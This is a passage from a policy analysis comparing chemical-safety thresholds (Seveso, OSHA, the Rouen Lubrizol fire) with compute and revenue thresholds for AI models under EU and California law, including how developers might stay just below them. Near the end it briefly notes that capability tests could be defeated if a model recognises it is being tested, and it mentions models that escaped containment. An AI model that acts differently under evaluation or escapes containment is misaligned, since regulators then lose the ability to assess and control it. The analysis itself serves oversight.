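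A proper test would need the quantities held at each site. Covered operators report them to the authorities, so researchers could look for an excess of chlorine stores just below 25 tonnes, where the upper tier begins. The lower-tier threshold is harder to study because operators below it do not have to notify anyone under the directive. An operator who has gone from 11 tonnes to 9 may disappear from the register. Researchers would have to find such sites through other permits or suppliers' delivery records.

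They would also have to add up the substances at each site. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 19 tonnes of ammonia has a lower-tier total of 0.98 under the summation rule, just below the threshold of 1, but it would not stand out in a chart of chlorine stocks alone.

We might expect some bunching because operators choose their tank sizes and delivery times, and avoiding either tier's duties saves money. But a factory can't always run on a smaller stock, and a late delivery that stops production may cost more than a safety report. The pollution studies show that firms respond to thresholds of this general kind, but they provide no estimate applicable to chlorine.

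### Less chlorine, or chlorine somewhere else

Keeping a smaller stock is lawful, and safety regulators often encourage it. According to SAFTENG's *Is “dispersal of inventory” an accepted method to maintain inventories*, a page for safety practitioners, OSHA (the American workplace safety agency) also accepts dispersal, or dividing a stock among separate places. A nonbinding appendix to OSHA's process safety standard suggests that employers consider dispersal if they can't feasibly reduce the stock.

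An American plant can fall outside the standard by dividing its stock, because OSHA applies its thresholds to each process. The threshold for anhydrous ammonia is 10,000 pounds, so a cold store with 16,000 pounds in one refrigeration system is over it. If the owner instead builds two unconnected systems of 8,000 pounds at opposite ends of the site, neither reaches the threshold. Separate vessels still count as one process if they are so close together that their contents could be involved in the same release, so the owner has to judge how far apart to put them. Dividing the stock this way would not help under the European directive, which counts the stock across the whole site.

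The American approach rewards a real improvement, since one failure can now release only half as much ammonia. But two systems have more pumps, valves and joints than one, so a small leak may become more likely. The site still holds 16,000 pounds, and an earthquake could damage both systems.

Regulators also have to check the owner's judgement. OSHA's instruction *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1992) required inspectors, on every planned safety inspection in general industry, to establish whether the standard applied to the site. Full process safety inspections took so much staff time that OSHA expected to carry out only a limited number each year, and it asked each regional office to propose five sites. OSHA has since archived the instruction and warns that it may no longer reflect its policy.

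A smaller stock can also mean more deliveries. Suppose a plant uses 180 tonnes of chlorine a year, keeps up to 20 tonnes on site and receives ten loads of 18 tonnes. To stay below 10 tonnes, it switches to 20 loads of 9 tonnes. A burst tank can now release at most half as much, though the gas would still reach about 79% as far by the simple cube-root estimate. But staff connect and disconnect the hose twice as often. If each delivery has a one in a million chance of causing a large leak, the expected rate of such leaks rises from once in 100,000 years to once in 50,000.

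Whether the neighbours are safer depends on how likely the tank is to burst and how much escapes from a leaking hose. A risk assessment could compare the two arrangements, but it would have the same uncertainties that the ASSURANCE teams found with ammonia. Once the works holds less than 10 tonnes, the directive no longer gives its operator a reason to make the comparison. Twice as many chlorine lorries, each with half the load, also pass the people who live along the delivery route.

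The safety gain is clearer when an operator replaces the substance. A waterworks that switches from chlorine gas to bleach no longer has a tank of toxic gas that could burst. Someone could mix the bleach with acid, but that danger is smaller.

An operator can also send part of the stock to another company. The directive adds up what one operator controls at a location, so a factory with 9 tonnes of chlorine and an independent warehouse next door with another 9 are separate sites. Neither reaches the lower tier, although a fire that spread between them could release all 18 tonnes.

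### The warehouses next to Lubrizol

Early on 26 September 2019, a fire spread across two neighbouring sites in Rouen, in northern France. Lubrizol, which makes lubricant additives, ran an upper-tier Seveso factory on one site. Next door, NL Logistique, part of the Normandie Logistique group, ran old port warehouses that were not a Seveso site. About 9,500 tonnes of material burned, including about 1,690 tonnes of Lubrizol's products in NL Logistique's warehouses, according to *Incendie sur deux sites industriels aux zones d'entreposage mitoyennes* (2020) by BARPI, the French government's industrial accident bureau. Nobody died, but the smoke plume was 22 kilometres long and soot fell up to 100 kilometres away.

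NL Logistique was storing 4,157 tonnes for Lubrizol, about half of the stock in its warehouses. The inquiries' published findings do not establish that Lubrizol moved stock next door to escape regulation, and the arrangement did not take it out of the upper tier, where it had been since 2009. The Assemblée nationale's *Mission d'information sur l'incendie d'un site industriel à Rouen* (2019) records Sylvain Schmitt, Normandie Logistique's president, telling a hearing that the warehouses held combustible goods and that the flammable and toxic ones stayed at Lubrizol.

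The inquiries did find that officials had the warehouses in the wrong legal class. Besides the Seveso tiers, France has three general regimes for industrial sites, from lightest to heaviest: declaration, registration and authorisation. Chevet, Homobono and colleagues (2020), in *L’incendie « Lubrizol / NL Logistique » du 26 septembre 2019 à Rouen*, traced how the mistake arose. In 1992 the government created a category for covered warehouses, which moved the site up to authorisation. In 2010 it introduced the registration regime, which then applied to the site because of its storage volume. Both times the site kept the rights of an existing installation, although the company had not filed for them. Officials went on supervising it as a declared site.

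The Rouen warehouses were above the threshold for a stricter regime, but the authorities did not apply that regime, so Rouen is not a case of bunching. A count based on the official register would have wrongly put the warehouses below the threshold, which makes it even harder to measure avoidance from such records.

The company and the regulators disagreed about who was responsible. At the hearing, deputies cited the regional inspectorate's view that the company had failed in its administrative duties, and the national regulator's complaint that the company had never clearly stated the quantities it stored. Schmitt, who took over the business in 2011, replied that inspectors had visited twice and never told the company that the buildings lacked anything the rules required. One visit was for a plan to protect the area around Lubrizol's factory, and the other followed Lubrizol's proposal to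 buy the warehouses.

In *Risques industriels*, a report for a Senate inquiry, Bonfanti-Dossat and Bonnefoy (2020) wrote that a declared site could apparently stay under the wrong regime indefinitely. They also found that the number of inspections at French industrial sites had almost halved in fifteen years, even though staff numbers had grown.

The legal status of the warehouses did affect one business decision. After Lubrizol put off buying them, the two companies considered a lease. Schmitt said that a lease would have ended the site's rights as an existing installation, leaving his company worse off if Lubrizol then decided not to buy. The companies waited, and the fire broke out before any lease or sale. The rule gave the owner a reason to leave old buildings as they were, though a lease would not necessarily have made the site safer, because Lubrizol wanted the space for more dangerous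 products.

The flash-point threshold mattered more to the fire itself. The flash point is the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to catch fire briefly, and French rules treat a liquid as flammable only if its flash point is below 93°C. Most of the Lubrizol products that burned were liquids with a flash point above that limit. Before the fire, experts almost unanimously considered a fire in such liquids a minor risk. But once the fire had started, the heat pierced the large plastic containers and the burning contents spread. Chevet and colleagues recommended extending one of the categories for flammable liquids to cover them. The regulators had drawn that category too narrowly, and no company had manipulated anything to keep these liquids out of it.

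Even the tonnage was hard to establish. An inspector can read the gauge on a chlorine tank, but Lubrizol's products at the two sites came in more than 600 varieties, many of them in drums. NL Logistique took about ten days to provide a full list of what had burned. Its managing director said that staff had lost access to their offices and computers, and that the regional inspectorate had distrusted the company's first figures and used Lubrizol's instead.

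When the government inspectors reported in February 2020, nobody had identified the cause of the fire, and they had no access to the evidence that prosecutors had seized. The inspectors explained how the site came to be in the wrong class, but they did not establish whether the right one would have prevented the fire. They found that the area where it started lacked adequate fire detection, and that weak extinguishing systems helped it to spread.

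Bonfanti-Dossat and Bonnefoy want companies to have dangerous products delivered "just in time" instead of routinely storing them on site. That would leave less to burn at a factory like Lubrizol's. But the products still have to be kept somewhere before delivery, and their Senate report warns that companies can keep dangerous goods in railway marshalling yards without any real control.

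## Do AI developers keep themselves below thresholds?

A developer that plans a training run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP could avoid Europe's presumption of systemic risk by cutting the run by 5%, and the model would be only slightly weaker. It could also use a method that reaches the same ability with less of the compute that the law counts. Researchers have described several such methods, but there is very little evidence that developers have used them to escape regulation.

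### Ways to use less counted compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing an existing model to train a new one, expanding a model, and spending more compute when the model answers. Developers already use these techniques for ordinary reasons, mainly to save money. CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, warns that such techniques may soon make training compute a poor proxy for risk.

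If a law counted only the first training run, a developer could stop training just below the threshold and then fine-tune the model heavily on general data. The 2023 American executive order did not rule this out. Europe and California have since prevented most such avoidance by counting fine-tuning too.

Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only if it used more than 15% of the original training compute. They calculated that a 2% improvement in a model's loss, about the smallest they could distinguish from chance, takes 14.4% more compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less. One public website hosts more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, so tracking every case would take up nearly all of a regulator's time.

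If a second company does the fine-tuning, a model can still pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold with apparently neither company having the heavier duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a limit for modifications of one-third of the original model's compute. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second company adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the first company stayed below the threshold and the second added only 22% of the original compute. The gap is narrow, because a single modification within the limit can take the total only to about 1.33 × 10²⁵.

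Model expansion means adding untrained parts to a trained model and then training the whole. The new parts learn faster because the old ones already work. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reduces training compute by 20% to 76%, so a model that would normally need 10²⁶ operations might need as few as 2.4 × 10²⁵. European rules count the compute used to train any weights that a developer reuses, but they do not adjust the threshold for this reduction. Pistillo and Villalobos propose halving the threshold for expanded models, or lowering it by four-fifths to be cautious.

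Extra compute used to run a model adds nothing to its training total. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each request can get the same performance with about a hundredth of the training compute. They propose converting the extra compute into an equivalent amount of training compute, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that used a thousand times the normal amount per request would count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

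They acknowledge that this route may be uneconomical. They assume that a model's normal compute per request grows roughly with the square root of its training compute, so the 10²⁶ model would normally need only ten times as much per request as the 10²⁴ model. The smaller model, running at a thousand times its normal level, would cost about a hundred times as much to serve as the larger one. A developer might accept that cost for a few valuable tasks, but is unlikely to for a chatbot with millions of users.

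### A teacher and a student

The remaining technique, reuse, has caused the most legal argument, especially over distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from answers or other training signals produced by a large "teacher" model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar methods can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten.

A tenfold saving in compute is probably too high an estimate for a typical case. Some of the evidence for it shows that student models are much smaller than their teachers, but not that they are equally capable. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

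Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a student model with 5 × 10²⁵. The teacher has a trillion weights and generates 5 trillion tokens of training text for the student. At two operations per weight for each token, generating that text takes another 10²⁵ FLOP. The student exceeds California's threshold of 10²⁶ only if officials also count the compute used to train the teacher.

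| Compute counted towards the student | Total (FLOP) | California's threshold, 10²⁶ | Europe's threshold, 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 5 × 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| The same, plus the teacher's writing | 6 × 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| The same, plus the teacher's training | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |

California has not settled whether a distilled model's compute includes the compute used to train its teacher. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, argues that the state's Department of Technology may need to include it. Otherwise, a developer could train a large teacher and release only a student of similar ability that falls outside the law's definition. New York's law raises the same question. Curl adds that a company that distils or fine-tunes someone else's model may not know how much compute went into it. Alibaba, for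 example, had not disclosed the compute used for the Qwen model he discusses.

The European guidelines don't require a developer to count the compute that trained the teacher, but they do require it to count the compute the teacher used to generate any non-public training data, including data the developer later discarded (the second row of the table). Counting this compute can matter for students close to the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the same teacher generated 1 trillion tokens for a student that took 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, generating them would add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and bring the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵.

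However, another passage in the guidelines treats any changes a developer makes to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as one technique that makes models hard to tell apart. A student that a developer distils from its own model might therefore inherit the teacher's legal status. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, the guidelines count the original model's compute towards smaller versions made from it. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the explicit exclusion of a teacher's training. The guidelines are not binding, so a court might decide differently.

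Pistillo and Villalobos propose that the law either cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold or set a threshold ten times lower for student models. Either change would cover the student in the example. Even if training a student from a teacher reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 2.5, and California lowered its threshold by the same factor to 4 × 10²⁵, the student's total would still be above it.

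The present gap most benefits a company that distils another company's model and has no large training run of its own. A company that trains both the teacher and the student gains less. In California, training the teacher already makes it a frontier developer, so it would mainly avoid publishing a report on the student. Pistillo and Villalobos also consider a developer that never releases the teacher. In their view, the success of that plan depends on whether regulators check for unreleased models. The European guidelines might cover such a teacher anyway, because they count a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it sells.

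### Why nobody has measured bunching

No published study appears to have tested whether AI models bunch just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. The curve-fitting method that researchers use for pollution permits would be hard to apply to AI models.

There are too few AI models to tell whether developers keep themselves below thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* reports about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. By comparison, the study of paid clean-up contractors in Massachusetts used more than 11,000 sites. Those contractors reduced the number of sites just above their threshold by 40%. Suppose a curve predicts ten models just above an AI threshold, and developers have moved the same share below it. Researchers would find six models. But chance alone would leave six or fewer about 13% of the time, so researchers could not be confident that any developer had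 avoided the threshold.

*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the leading models move from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ floating-point operations in about a year and a half. A cluster just below a threshold may therefore consist of models whose successors will soon pass it, and data from before the law are a poor baseline.

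Each model's compute total is also uncertain. For 23 models, estimates based on chips and those based on model size differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, according to Erben and colleagues. A model at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by one method could be at 1.1 × 10²⁵ by the other. The European Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30%, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ for a model that took 1.17 × 10²⁵. Errors of this size would make any cluster of models near the threshold harder to detect.

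Outsiders have no official compute figure for most recent closed models. They can try to infer a model's compute from its test scores, but they would overestimate the compute of a distilled model that performs like a larger one, and so put it on the wrong side of the threshold. Ansari points out that regulators also have no technical way to tell whether a developer has used distillation or fine-tuning to stay below a threshold.

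Even a clear cluster of models just below a threshold would not by itself show avoidance, because developers have other reasons to build smaller models. A smaller model costs less to train, answers faster and is cheaper to run for millions of users. Some developers also cannot get enough chips to train a larger one. DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of the training compute set as the European threshold, but this does not show avoidance without evidence that the threshold influenced the model's size.

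The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, could run a better test than outside researchers. Developers of general-purpose models below 10²⁵ FLOP must keep technical documentation on training and give it to the office on request, although many open-source models are exempt. The office could compare the number of models just below 10²⁵ with the number just below a figure that has no legal meaning, such as 3 × 10²⁵. An excess just below 10²⁵ but not below the other figure would suggest that developers were responding to the law. Planning documents would be stronger evidence, particularly if they showed that a developer had cut a training run short after its lawyers calculated the total compute.

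### What developers say and do

Developers sometimes state that they are below a threshold. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on a family of language models, reports about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the larger model and 1.6 × 10²³ for the smaller, and concludes that neither triggers the European rules on systemic risk. Both figures are less than a twentieth of the threshold, too far below it to suggest that the developer was deliberately avoiding it. However, the calculation depends on what the developer counts. The total listed for one earlier model in the series covers only the equivalent of 49 hours on a single chip, used to adjust an existing model. The figures therefore appear to leave out the compute that trained the original.

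An industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, comes closer to describing avoidance. It responded to a draft that would have added a modifier's compute to the original developer's, and warned that companies might avoid minor safety modifications to stay below the threshold. The final guidelines exempt most companies that modify someone else's model, but the original developer must still count any compute it adds. If safety training added 2% to the compute of a model at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total would be about 1.01 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

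The warning is a prediction from a party with an interest in looser rules, whose paper also asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and to stop counting compute spent on artificial training data. But Erben and colleagues, who were advising the Commission, also expect each definition of counted compute to encourage designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose. They add that a threshold could discourage useful methods such as merging models. Merging two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP brings the total above 10²⁵, even though the merged model may be only a little better than either.

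The behaviour of the largest developers suggests that they do not keep themselves below thresholds. Erben and colleagues find that the industry has tended to use efficiency gains to build larger models instead of cutting its total compute. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to exceed it soon. A company competing to build the best model would lose far more by staying below the threshold than it would save on safety reports. If any developers do avoid thresholds, they are more likely to be smaller ones whose models would end up near a threshold anyway.

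### Staying below a revenue threshold

California counts affiliates' revenue towards its $500 million threshold, so a large company can't avoid the threshold by putting its models in a subsidiary with little revenue. Delaying revenue is a more feasible way to avoid it, because the law uses the previous calendar year's total. A developer heading for $520 million in 2026 could delay a $25 million contract until January, finish the year at $495 million and escape the heavier duties throughout 2027. Such a delay would help less under the proposed FRONTIER Act, which uses a rolling 36-month period, because the postponed revenue would count as soon as it arrived.

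There is no public evidence of a developer keeping itself below a threshold, and the incentive looks weak. A company growing fast enough to approach $500 million in revenue would probably pass that figure the next year anyway, and investors tend to dislike delayed sales.

Revenue thresholds can also cover companies that nobody meant to regulate. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively. He reads California's law as counting the compute used to train an open-weight model towards any fine-tuned version. If the total exceeded 10²⁶ operations, Airbnb could become a frontier developer by adapting the model for customer service, and it has more than enough revenue to face the heavier duties. If the law did not count the original compute, companies that build products on open-weight models could offer nearly the best abilities available with little oversight.

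Curl would count all the compute but limit the law to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would exclude Airbnb but still cover Google. However, officials would have to decide how much AI development is "substantial", and companies could dispute those decisions.

### Judging one's own model

A developer can stay below a capability threshold through the way it interprets its own evidence, which is a softer form of avoidance. The closest industrial parallel is the Massachusetts contractors who gave lower scores to the sites they were paid to clean up. Anthropic's private estimate in August 2026 raises the same suspicion, because it put the pace of the company's research just short of the doubling specified in its policy.

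A biased assessor would produce an estimate just below a threshold, but an honest one could easily do so too when the uncertainty is so wide. Developers have also made judgements against their commercial interests, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with Astra. The contractors' bias became visible only because thousands of sites had scores on the same scale. AI companies have made far fewer threshold judgements, and they use different thresholds, which they periodically rewrite.

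European law gives a developer less freedom to decide for itself. A developer that contests the presumption of systemic risk must still meet its duties while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot avoid them by citing its safeguards, because the Commission regards a well-protected model as still posing systemic risk.

### When a smaller total means less danger

A chlorine operator that cuts its stock to leave the Seveso regime has less chlorine to release. Similarly, Heim and Koessler point out that a developer that simply uses less training compute gets a weaker model. Distillation weakens this link between compute and capability. If it saves 60% of the compute, a distilled model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP performs like an ordinary model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold.

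The teacher model also remains on its developer's servers, where staff can use it and thieves can try to copy it, much as chlorine moved to the warehouse next door can still leak. If the developer publishes the student model's weights, anyone can download a model with much of the teacher's capability.

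## How do regulators catch dangers below the threshold and keep it current?

A badly run store with 9.8 tonnes of chlorine, or a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP that is good at hacking, can be dangerous despite falling below the relevant threshold. Legislators can create duties or powers that apply regardless of the threshold, or they can change the threshold. Industrial safety law does both. European AI law allows both, but the Commission does not appear to have designated any model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk, and it has not moved that threshold.

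### General duties in industry

The US Clean Air Act has a "general duty clause" for anyone who produces, processes, handles or stores extremely hazardous substances. According to EPA's *Guidance for Conducting Risk Management Program Inspections under Clean Air Act* (2011), owners must identify the hazards of an accidental release, design and maintain a safe facility, and minimise the consequences of any release. The clause has no fixed list of chemicals and no threshold quantity, whereas EPA's Risk Management Program covers about 13,000 facilities that hold more than a threshold quantity of one of 140 listed substances.

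The program's threshold for chlorine is 2,500 pounds (about 1.1 tonnes). A waterworks with 2,400 pounds does not have to send EPA a risk management plan, but if its owner lets the valves corrode, EPA can act under the general duty clause.

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act also has no minimum tonnage. A store with 9.8 tonnes of chlorine is outside the major-accident rules, but its operator must protect workers and neighbours so far as is reasonably practicable. If fitting a shut-off valve is reasonably practicable, HSE can order the operator to do it.

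A general duty doesn't tell the regulator where the dangerous sites are. Sites in the Risk Management Program have to submit a plan, but a site covered only by the general duty clause submits nothing, so inspectors may first hear of it after an accident.

Member states can also go further than the Seveso list. The directive is an environmental measure, and Article 193 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets countries adopt stricter environmental protection if it is compatible with the treaties. German authorities, for example, can impose upper-tier duties on a lower-tier site when necessary to prevent a major accident or limit its effects. France has its own licensing regimes for sites outside Seveso, including the warehouses next to Lubrizol.

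### Designating a single model

Developers whose AI models fall below the European threshold have no comparable safety duty under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer of a general-purpose model must document certain information, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. None of these duties requires testing for dangerous abilities. Liability for damage applies at any level of compute, but only after the harm has occurred.

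The Commission can fill part of this gap by designating a model as having systemic risk. To do so, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the act. These include the number of weights, the quality and size of the training data, the compute used, and the kinds of input and output the model handles, according to Prighter's *Annex XIII*. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Reach is also a criterion, and the act presumes a high impact on the European market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

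DeepSeek's R1, which was trained with about a third of the threshold compute, shows how the Commission's power to designate models might work. The Commission could have compared R1's benchmark scores and number of users with those of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and designated R1 if the figures were equivalent. But R1's weights were public from the day of its release, so although designation could have imposed duties on DeepSeek, it could not have recalled existing copies.

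A panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June 2026, can prompt the Commission to act. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert allows the Commission to demand information and documents from the developer. A developer whose model is designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

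There is no official sign that the European Commission has used the power. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, reports that the panel contributed questions to information requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. Neither that report nor the Commission's general description of the panel, updated the same month, mentions an alert or a designation. This doesn't prove that the power is unused, but a designation should eventually become public because the act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

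California's SB 53 gives the state no designation power. A developer that has never trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has no frontier-developer duties under the law, however dangerous its models are. To regulate such a developer, the state would have to rely on other law or change the definition.

### How the Seveso list changes

The Seveso Directive's hazard categories depend on a separate European law on classifying chemicals, so reclassifying a chemical such as nitric acid can change the Directive's scope. Under the reclassification that Wilday and colleagues examined, nitric acid of 40% strength or more would fall into the most toxic category, where the tiers begin at 5 and 20 tonnes. For acid between 10% and 40%, the tiers would begin at 50 and 200 tonnes.

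A metal-treatment works that held 30 tonnes of 45% acid, and no other substances that counted under Seveso, would have gone from having no duties under the directive straight to the upper tier. If it had diluted the same acid to 35%, it would have held about 39 tonnes and stayed outside the directive. Trade associations and companies expected about a tenth of the 40 to 80 newly covered British sites to enter at the upper tier, and about 20 existing lower-tier sites to move up to it.

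Removing a substance is slower. Under Article 4, the Commission must consider both normal and foreseeable abnormal conditions before it proposes an exclusion, and the European Parliament and the Council must then pass the exclusion as legislation. In 2014, two years after the directive entered into force, officials were still discussing how the procedure would work.

New toxicity data can therefore bring sites under the directive without a vote, while an exclusion needs a new law. This favours safety but keeps some harmless sites under the rules for years. Regulators can also correct the classification itself. The European Union eventually put nitric acid of up to 70% strength in a milder category, with thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes, which would have left the metal-treatment works outside the directive.

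### The dispute over 10²⁵

The Commission can change the AI threshold much more easily than it can remove a chemical from the Seveso Directive. Article 51 of the AI Act lets it amend the figure and add benchmarks and other indicators through delegated acts. The Commission adopts these itself, and they take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons for such changes.

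Governments began asking for a change to the threshold before the duties applied. In January 2025, France wanted the Commission to update it by 2 August that year (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission intended to brief member states on its plans that September.

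The AI Act's threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP when the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it remains so in December. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. In June the Council gave final approval to amendments to the Act that left the rules for general-purpose models in place, according to DLA Piper.

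Cheaper computing is a reason to raise the threshold, while better training methods are a reason to lower it, which makes the Commission's hesitation easier to understand. Raising it to 10²⁶ would exempt many models that are well behind the leaders, but also some efficient models that are not. To catch those, the Commission would have to rely on its power to designate models, and there is no public record of it using that power.

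California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, and to recommend whether to update them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the threshold of 10²⁶ operations or $500 million in revenue.

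### How many models will the thresholds cover?

The newest reliable count is still from April 2025, when about 30 public models were above 10²⁵ FLOP. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how that number would grow. They first projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 30% to 40% of that compute to training released models, then divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

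The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two columns of figures are running totals, while the last column counts only models released that year.

| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
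| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method against the numbers of models above several thresholds from 2020 to 2023, and all of them fell within the 90% intervals. This was a limited test because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Their database also leaves out obscure models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

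The number of models subject to legal duties could be larger or smaller than the forecast. For example, European law does not apply to a model available only in China, but it can apply to a company that heavily modifies someone else's model. Still, the median forecast implies 32 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is roughly one person for each new model forecast for 2026, not counting any work to re-examine older models.

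### A threshold that follows the largest model

Under one version of a relative threshold, the regulator would look up the largest training run every three months and cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. If the largest run had used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold for the next quarter would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. As the last column of the table shows, the forecast number of new models covered stays at 14 to 16 a year through 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing.

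A relative threshold also fits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. A fixed number matches that definition less well over time.

However, a model does not become safer because a rival trains a bigger one. Suppose the largest run grows tenfold, to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a new model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is exempt from duties that would have applied a quarter earlier. Regulators would not raise the chlorine threshold because a company had built a larger tank. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being near the frontier.

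One argument for a relative threshold is that society has had time to prepare for abilities that older models already had. For example, companies may have fixed the software flaws that last year's models could find. This argument is more plausible for hacking than for biological weapons, where developing a new vaccine or improving the screening of DNA orders may take years. A relative threshold would also be hard to apply while developers keep their compute secret, because a company could not be sure whether it was covered without knowing how much compute a competitor had used.

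### Compute first, then capability tests

A two-stage design would use compute only to decide which models must be tested, and the test results to decide which developers have the heavy duties. EPA's Risk Management Program works somewhat like this. A threshold quantity brings a chemical process into the program, and the owner then has to analyse the worst possible release. The duties are lighter if that release would not reach the public, the process has had no accident with specified off-site effects in five years, and the owner has coordinated emergency plans with local responders.

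For AI, the main gain would be fewer false positives. Suppose the compute filter catches 100 models, 20 of them dangerous. If the tests identify 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones, 26 models keep the heavy duties instead of 100. Regulators could then use a lower filter, such as 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have caught R1.

But in the same example, the tests clear two dangerous models. More could pass if the test is poor, the model recognises it or the developer wants to escape the duties. The second stage also comes too late for some precautions, because a developer has to protect a model's weights from theft during training, before anyone can run the final tests. The compute filter should therefore still trigger duties on notification, security and incident reporting, and a good test result should remove only the more expensive duties.

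European law allows such a system, because compute only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can add benchmarks. The Commission's research centre has published a proposal for identifying these capabilities and a study of using a model's reach as a criterion (both listed in European Commission, 2025). Finding enough people to run the tests would be harder than fitting the system within the law.

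Developers currently do most of the testing. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, objects that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' compute figures and test results. EPA's inspection guidance likewise states that nobody can establish full compliance at a chemical site without on-site or independent verification.

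The AI Office has been able to demand access to models since August, and experts from the scientific panel may carry out evaluations. In November, through the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the office also asked for expert advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. But thorough tests take time. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on a single question, the pace of AI research. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. California has a similar shortage, and *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, calls for a stronger evaluation system there.

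Outside companies could do some of the testing, but the Massachusetts clean-up contractors show the danger of letting a client choose and pay its own assessor. A regulator could instead assign the testers and charge developers a fee. Until the regulator has enough testers, good results from a developer's own tests should not be enough to exempt its model from the heavier duties.
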